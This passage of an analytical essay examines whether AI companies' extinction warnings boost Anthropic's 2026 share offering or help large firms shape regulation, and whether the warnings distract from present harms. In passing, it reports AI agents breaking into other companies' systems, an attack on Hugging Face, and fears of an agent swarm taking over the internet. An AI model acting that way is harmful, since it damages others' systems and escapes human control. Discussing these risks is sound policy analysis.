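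The sentence is therefore poor evidence either that the executives are sincere or that they used fear to sell shares. No rule obliged Anthropic to mention danger in the founders' letter at the front of the prospectus. The founders still wrote there that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and, as Mint observed, they presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. The letter fits Seymour's account of how danger justifies investment much more closely than the risk factor does, so it is better evidence of a sales pitch.

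### The sale

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion in total. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion privately from large companies, including Nvidia and Google.

The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. First-day rises are common because banks tend to set the offer price a little below what buyers will pay. But Anthropic's shares rose while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3% and the wider market fell for the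 sixth day running, so general optimism about technology doesn't explain the rise.

Dario Amodei kept up his warnings around Anthropic's share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that he spoke of losing control over increasingly powerful systems and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure they were safe. In *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, Heffernan (2026) recalled that in 2024 he had called it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for praising what you own. She thought he was now screaming his book.

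Yet a promise to delay products is an unusual thing to offer shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this arrangement. Amodei's warnings gave investors who believed him a reason to expect lower profits, and presumably made less of an impression on those who didn't.

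### What the investors were buying

The warnings did not frighten away enough buyers to spoil the sale, but its success doesn't establish that they attracted any, because Anthropic's rapid growth could have been reason enough to buy. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported, and it took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of September, the company had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier.

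Investors' stated doubts were also about business. They worried about how long the growth could last, cheaper open-source models, and the cost of computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Anthropic has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing power and data centres. One investor, Gavin Ezekowitz, told Moran that the market might now judge AI by "the outcomes from all that compute". Such remarks show that investors had many other concerns, though they don't rule out that some bought for darker reasons.

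A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of growth on Anthropic's valuation from the effect of warnings. In late May, before Coxon's resignation, investors in a private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its run-rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had just passed $47 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By 31 October the run-rate was $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Dividing each valuation by the run-rate at the time gives the price investors paid per dollar of yearly revenue.

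| 2026 | Valuation | Latest run-rate | Price per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, private funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | $20.50 |
| 18 November, offer price | about $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | $18.50 |
| 19 November, first day's close | about $1.75 trillion | $81 billion | $21.60 |

Investors paid roughly the same for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue after the September warnings as before. This comparison shows no sign that Coxon and Hubinger added hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value, or that they caused a large loss.

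The calculation can't rule out a smaller effect. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets larger and its growth slows, so a steady price per dollar might hide a premium. The fall in AI shares in November might hide one too. Anthropic's leaders had also been warning of catastrophe long before May, so the first figure may already include any effect of those warnings.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, Polymarket bettors gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth $2 trillion or more on its first day of trading. Anthropic briefly reached that value at the opening and then closed well below it. This does not show that the warnings lowered the price. An event with a 60% chance fails to happen two times in five, and in the meantime Jensen Huang had also unexpectedly resigned as head of Nvidia, which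 unsettled owners of AI shares.

### How a risk of extinction affects a share price

Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic's shares doesn't prove that they thought Hubinger was exaggerating. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, a 2026 column in The Business Times, explains that investors who believed him could still buy, because they would make money if the fears were wrong, and if the fears were right, nothing would matter to them any more, including their losses.

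Suppose that a share in Anthropic will be worth *V* if humanity survives, that a share in a supermarket chain will be worth *W*, and that both will be worth nothing if humanity dies out, which has probability *d*. The expected values are (1 − *d*)*V* and (1 − *d*)*W*. Their ratio is *V*/*W* whatever *d* is, so fear of extinction gives an investor no reason to choose the supermarket share over the Anthropic share.

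Fear of extinction could still lead someone to spend the money now instead of investing it. Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance over ten years works out to about 1% a year, so an investor who accepted it should want an annual return about one percentage point higher from every investment, including the supermarket. Ordinary changes in interest rates are often larger than that.

Smaller disasters matter more to the share price because they could ruin Anthropic without ruining the supermarket. A government might ban Anthropic's models after an accident, or a court might award enormous damages against the company. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that a serious incident at any AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter rules. A warning can make investors think that a ban is more likely, but also that the technology is more powerful. Whether the share price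 rises depends on which effect is larger.

A small difference in investors' estimates can decide whether a warning raises or lowers Anthropic's value, as some invented figures show. Suppose investors think that Anthropic will be worth $5 trillion if its AI learns to do most office work, $1 trillion if it doesn't, and nothing if a government closes the company. They put the chance of closure at 5% and, if the company stays open, the chance of such capable AI at 20%. Anthropic is then worth 0.95 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1), or $1.71 trillion. If a frightening warning raises the chance of capable AI to 25% and the chance of closure to 10%, the company is worth 0.90 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1), or $1.8 trillion, about 5% more. If the chance of closure had risen to 15% instead, the value would have fallen slightly, to $1.7 trillion.

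Marx and Big Technology disagree about these quantities, and neither measures them. Marx expects investors to notice the power, while Big Technology expects them to notice the politicians.

A high share price also leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but everyone else would bear the rest of the damage. DMNews made this complaint about the sale, writing that investors can buy the upside but "nobody can buy out of the downside". An investor might therefore fully believe Hubinger's post and still buy the shares, for the same reason that people invest in companies whose pollution they expect to be deadly.

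### Evidence that could settle it

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can measure how the price moves just after a warning. They would compare that movement with what they would expect from the rest of the market, and attribute the difference to the warning. One warning would prove little, because share prices move for many reasons, but dozens might show a pattern. Researchers could not do this directly for Coxon's resignation in September, because Anthropic had no public share price then.

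Many warnings arrive with news about what AI can do, which makes it hard to tell which of the two investors are responding to. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited this estimate when it brought its predictions forward by five months, and its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Investors could reasonably welcome METR's finding and ignore Lifland's fear. To measure the effect of fear alone, researchers would need warnings that contain no technical news. Hubinger's post comes close, because prominent people had been giving similar odds for years, although it did reveal how worried Anthropic's own staff were.

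Surveys could help if researchers designed them as experiments. They might give two groups of professional investors the same facts about a company's models, revenue and costs, add an extinction warning for one group, and ask everyone what they would pay for a share. The warning would play the same role as the labels in Bushman and Stack's study. Asking investors why they bought Anthropic shares would be less informative, since few would admit that an extinction warning had made the shares more appealing, and some might not know whether it had.

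Comparing companies is difficult. SpaceX raised a similar sum in June with a much shorter list of risks, so a company can attract money without 93 pages of them. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches, and Musk has given odds of catastrophe as high as Hinton's. OpenAI is a closer match for Anthropic, but its leaders also give warnings, and Altman said that it had delayed its own share sale to deal with safety concerns. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, but most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so its share price is a poor guide to what investors would pay for a developer that sells AI and tells people not to worry about it.

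## Warnings and regulation: do they help large companies write the rules?

A warning about AI can help a company by impressing legislators, even if it does nothing for the share price. In Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, Scott Alexander called regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings. The idea is that if governments believe AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may leave it to a few large, well-connected companies. Alexander considers this explanation clearly false. It is easier to check than a claim about investors' feelings, because companies that lobby leave evidence such as letters, testimony and donations.

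### How a safety rule can favour a large company

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses his theory to answer President Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler would presumably have replied that they seek rules that would bankrupt other companies.

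Suppose, using invented figures, that a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire auditors and report accidents, and that this costs $10 million a year regardless of sales. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with sales of $20 million would have to spend half, so it closes. If competition from such start-ups would otherwise have cost the large company $30 million a year in profit, the law leaves it $20 million a year better off.

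Now suppose the law exempts any company with sales below $500 million. The large company still pays its $10 million, but the start-up stays in business and keeps taking customers. The large company therefore gains nothing from the law, at least until the start-up grows close to the limit. The first thing to check in a suspected case of capture is therefore which companies have to comply.

A licensing requirement could help a large company more than a fixed cost would, because a rival may have to wait for permission to train a model, or may never get it. In 2023, The Conversation quoted Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, a company that gave its models away, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat", business slang for a barrier to competitors. It quoted him alongside a memo, purportedly leaked from Google, which said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat.

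Limits on open models would help the sellers of closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the internal values set in training, lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it for free. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use. If a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy, or held them liable for whatever strangers did with one, few would publish weights, and companies that sell access to their own models would lose some of their cheapest competition.

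Axios described a version of this mechanism in July 2026, when several AI executives were asking for federal rules. It said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". Warnings contribute to this because legislators seldom demand licences for products they consider harmless.

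### Ng and LeCun in October 2023

Andrew Ng made the charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review at the end of October 2023, days before governments met in Britain to discuss AI safety. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. He added that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

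Ng has interests of his own. He co-founded Google Brain and the education companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, and he taught Altman at Stanford, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) noted. He also runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which strict rules might burden. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, so some of his interests now conflict.

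In a post on 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He was addressing Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun thus accused the executives of seeking regulatory capture intentionally, but criticised the academics only for the effect of what they said. He feared that a few companies in America and China would control everything people read and see.

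LeCun worked for Meta at the time, and The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out that Meta relied on open models such as Llama. A rule against publishing weights would have hurt Meta far more than OpenAI. LeCun has since left Meta and, according to Astral Codex Ten, now runs a $3 billion AI company. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were all calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that suited their own products.

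The companies' later conduct only partly supports Ng's claim about open source. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in favour of open models. Two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused of wanting to ban open models were therefore defending them, at least on paper. Anthropic was not among the signatories Axios named. Three days later Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one).

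Those controls are aimed mainly at China, whose developers publish some of the strongest open models and compete with Anthropic on price. The argument for regulatory capture is stronger here than with safety audits, because the controls directly benefit Anthropic's business. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times later accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". But someone who sincerely feared a race with China would ask for the same controls.

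### Cruz, Vance and Sacks

Republican politicians soon made this argument too. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, JD Vance, then a senator, worried that chief executives who warned of terrible dangers were asking for rules that would protect their position. As vice president, he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit. Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered politics, and Peter Thiel, whose funds invest in technology companies, paid for much of his Senate campaign.

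Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued along similar lines in 2024 and became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee the next year. He opposed most AI regulation anyway, and the capture argument let him present that opposition as support for small business. In 2025 he championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it, though companies that wanted regulation to crush their rivals should have fought it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

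The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media).

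Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and the start-ups he wanted to protect are the kind venture capitalists own. Gizmodo remarked that he seemed worried about everyone's regulatory capture except his own. Anthropic's defenders had financial stakes too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his investment firm, Greylock, had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025).

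The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a long rebuttal that quoted Vance in support of his position. The most useful evidence against Sacks's charge was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed and the governor had signed two weeks before Sacks's post. Its heaviest duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would barely affect the start-ups Sacks had in mind. He could still argue that a different law in each state would burden them, or that legislators would lower the threshold later, but SB 53 itself did neither of these things.

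### The policy fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that the network was pushing policymakers to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, and that this focus might also benefit AI companies with ties to the network.

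The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed these fellows. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and finds them one- or two-year posts in government or at think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start it, the Washington Examiner later reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy had also backed OpenAI early on. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

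Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench existing monopolies "even further". The New American reprinted her remarks and also quoted Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, who said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows.

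The fellowships gave people worried about catastrophe a better hearing than most campaigners get. But to show capture, critics would have to point to a rule that the fellows helped write and that favoured OpenAI or Anthropic over smaller firms. Congress passed no licensing law. The most ambitious safety bill of the period came from California, and one of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. The companies that were supposed to benefit from the network mostly opposed the bill.

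### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. This fits the simple account of regulatory capture better than anything else on record, because Altman ran the company with the most famous product and was inviting the government to decide who could compete with it. A week later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold should need no licence or audit, but it gave no figure for the threshold.

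Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that Altman called for governments to regulate superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed. He therefore hadn't invented this position to protect ChatGPT. But he also wrote then that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI, which considered itself one of the good guys.

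OpenAI sought lighter regulation in Brussels. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI had lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves, a category that carries heavy duties under the act. The month before, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he quickly withdrew the remark. Two years later, at a Senate hearing that Cruz chaired, he said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models, which is close to the opposite of the licensing he had proposed in 2023. Either he had changed his mind or he had supported licences only while they were hypothetical.

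California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, forced the companies to take a position on specific legislation. The final version applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any copies of the model under their control. The state could have sued them if their model caused a catastrophe and they had not taken reasonable care. Someone who adapted another company's model would have become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the additional training.

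OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. Investors and start-up founders campaigned against it on behalf of small companies, though no small company was then spending $100 million to train a model. Anthropic asked for amendments to weaken the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm had occurred, got several of the changes it wanted, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill.

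Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Critics had said it would crush small developers, but one of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

The companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't refute the capture charge, though Alexander's side of the argument often treats it as a refutation. The bill would have imposed costs on the large companies while exempting their small rivals. A company that cared only about profit would oppose such a bill, just as it would support one that burdened everybody equally, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would refuse a rule that protected it from competitors. Still, people who warn of catastrophe were able to produce a bill that the largest companies didn't want, which counts against the effect claim and against the idea that the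 advocates are doing the industry's work.

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires developers of models above the same computing threshold to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. Meta lobbied against the bill, then called it a positive step after it passed.

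Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a better test than the opposition to SB 1047, because Anthropic was well above the revenue limit and start-ups were below it, so the law gave it no advantage over them. The law may have given Anthropic an advantage over large rivals that had been less careful, since it already published such plans and Meta and Musk's xAI would have more catching up to do. The fines were also small for Anthropic, at most $1 million per violation when its revenue was already in the billions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another that it actually meant. He suspects that a determined company could easily game any required report.

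| Measure | Who carries the main duties | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support |
| Code of practice for the EU AI Act, 2025 (voluntary) | Strictest part: models above 10²⁵ operations | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
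| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Asked for other standards to count instead | Did not endorse | Opposed, later called it a positive step | Endorsed |
| White House accord, 2026 (voluntary) | The companies that sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The companies were most willing to agree when a measure was voluntary or cheap. This suggests a less dramatic kind of capture, in which companies accept and help write weak rules so that legislators don't impose strong ones. People who study regulation have complained that the debate about AI concentrates on barriers to entry and overlooks this kind of capture. But companies hardly need warnings of extinction to achieve it. A company that wants mild rules would do better to say its products are safe, as most of the biggest technology firms do.

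### Money for elections

The companies and their owners also funded political campaigns. In August 2025, Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It is a network of political action committees, which collect donations and spend them on elections, and it advocates light federal rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill resembling California's. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to AI.

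On the other side, two former congressmen founded Public First to support candidates who favour safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its campaigning arm in February 2026. A critic can reasonably see this as buying influence, but the simple story of regulatory capture fits Anthropic at most, because most of the industry's money was going to people who opposed the rules Anthropic wanted. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI kept its distance from Leading the Future. Still, if OpenAI hoped to gain from strict safety laws, it would be odd for its president to spend millions defeating the people who write them.

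### A shorter review in June 2026

An executive order of June 2026 fits the milder kind of capture much better. In May, Politico obtained a draft that would have given the federal government 90 days to examine powerful new models. According to PPC Land, Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic called the final order an important step and that Google also welcomed it. The companies hadn't simply won, since the government gained some new oversight, but industry lobbying had cut the review period by two thirds before they praised the order.

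The following month Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, though testing would be voluntary at first. Such a body could put experts to work much faster than a new agency, but its budget would depend on the companies whose products it judged.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly building its own successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, which suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had opposed a pause because models were then too weak for researchers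 to learn much from them.

He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

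The second step worries people who study competition, because companies that agree to hold back their output are normally breaking antitrust law, and Amodei wanted the government to permit it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would benefit Anthropic enormously, because heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

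Whether a limit on AI development protects the leading companies depends on how it works. Amodei had suggested either capping the computing power that companies use for research or stopping any model that becomes too capable before its safeguards are ready. A proportional cap on computing could keep companies in their current ranking, whereas a limit on capability restricts the first company to reach it and lets those behind catch up. By November Amodei preferred the limit on capability, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This was the worse choice for a company that only wanted to protect its lead, although Anthropic may expect to meet the safety conditions sooner than its rivals.

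The American Conservative's point about new companies is weaker. A start-up that builds an application on another company's model doesn't train frontier models, and one that can raise the money to train them can probably afford an audit. Lawfare noted that Amodei, in an essay published in January 2026, repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies. Rules for frontier models would most burden the firms in between, such as a well-funded newcomer with a few hundred employees that is trying to overtake Anthropic.

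Karpf and The American Conservative agree that Anthropic would gain, but only The American Conservative treats the danger of capture as a reason to distrust the rules. Karpf thinks that a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Because of the danger of capture, he wants somebody outside the industry to police it.

### Who would choose the evaluators

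Critics on the right also object to who would do the evaluating. The American Conservative asserts that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and claims that the regulation would rely on institutions that are all controlled by Anthropic, its investors or Amodei's relatives and friends.

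Hot Air's own summary of the plan contradicts this, since it says that government agencies would run the mandatory tests or license others to run them. The concern is still reasonable, because few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked together, shared donors or lived in the same houses. Evaluators could go easy on old friends without being bribed. Companies in other industries also pay their own auditors, and accounting scandals have shown that this can fail badly, so a law would need to specify who hires the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

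### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

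Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of these measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own.

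The accord doesn't fit the simple account of regulatory capture, because it puts no burden on start-ups, requires no licences and leaves open models alone. A critic should be more interested in the signatories' promise to meet regularly to write standards, and in the remark, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress later copied those standards into law, six of the largest companies in the business would have drafted the rules for everybody.

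It is less clear that warnings of extinction produced the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, though neither has tended to give such warnings, and it followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Those incidents would have embarrassed the government into acting even if nobody had warned of extinction.

### Back to licences

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) went beyond the accord and asked for binding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would also test it, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Parekh calls this power to block training, combined with the limit on capability, close to "a license to train". Companies would also have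 to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait itself, and Amodei said it had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

This resembles Altman's 2023 proposal, so the objection that licensing would shield large companies from competitors applies here too. Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-serving. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company trying to shape regulation in its own favour would ask for a single federal rule that overrides state laws and protects it in court. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that no one should rely on self-regulation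 by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI's own essay, published the same day, called for shared limits on superintelligence but, by Parekh's account, gave the government no role in enforcing them.

Anthropic will wait 14 days alone but might wait 60 to 90 if its rivals had to as well. If it cared only about safety, it might wait longer alone, and if it cared only about its market position, it wouldn't wait at all.

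Amodei also can't be sure of getting the law he asked for. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Representative Casar responded to the essay within hours by promoting the bill he had written with Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The ban would stop Anthropic as well as start-ups.

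## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

A ban on uncontrollable AI would not help an artist whose pictures a company has already copied, or a job applicant rejected by biased software. Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction argue that these victims wait longer for help because legislators are focused on the risk of extinction.

Shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that money and attention are finite, so whatever people spend on a speculative danger is unavailable for harms that AI causes now. Those harms, he wrote, include errors, bias, surveillance, lost jobs, growing inequality, and the energy and raw materials that computing consumes. In his view, companies gain because talking about a distant threat costs them far less than repairing present damage. He predicted that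 action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to friendly computer science laboratories.

Calo counts some of the signatories as friends and thinks most are genuinely afraid, though he suspects that market forces also influenced them. His prediction was too gloomy, since worry about catastrophe has produced at least one binding law, California's SB 53.

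Attention is limited, but Calo's argument also requires that talk of extinction take attention from AI's present harms. It might instead take attention from other subjects, such as tax reform or football, or interest people who would otherwise have ignored AI. The argument also requires that the lost attention lead to weaker rules for companies. That might not happen, because legislators could continue to work on biased software even if newspapers neglected it.

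Some experts made this complaint before ChatGPT was released. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues. One remarked that vivid thought experiments make a risk easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it is the greatest danger.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic parrots" is their unflattering name for language models. The Future of Life Institute annoyed them by citing the paper in its pause letter of March 2023. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

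The four replied in a joint statement that DAIR (2023) published three days after the letter. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers, immigrants who face "digital border walls", and workers traumatised by filtering what models produce.

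They proposed that companies label synthetic media, disclose the data and design behind their models, and be accountable for what their products generate.

The statement also objects that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" make it sound as if software acts by itself, when people at a company decided to build and sell it. This objection doesn't depend on attention being scarce. Suppose a government uses a faulty program to cut someone's benefits. If the public discusses what "the AI" decided, people may focus on the right harm and still blame the software instead of the people responsible.

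However, the statement is weak evidence of distraction. The authors disliked the letter's priorities, but they didn't show that anyone had stopped working on discrimination or labour conditions because of it. They also agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed two years earlier. So the letter publicised one of their own remedies, along with much that they considered fantasy.

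### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, took up the argument in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful, and the executives decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. As long as the science seemed unsettled, governments had a reason to wait.

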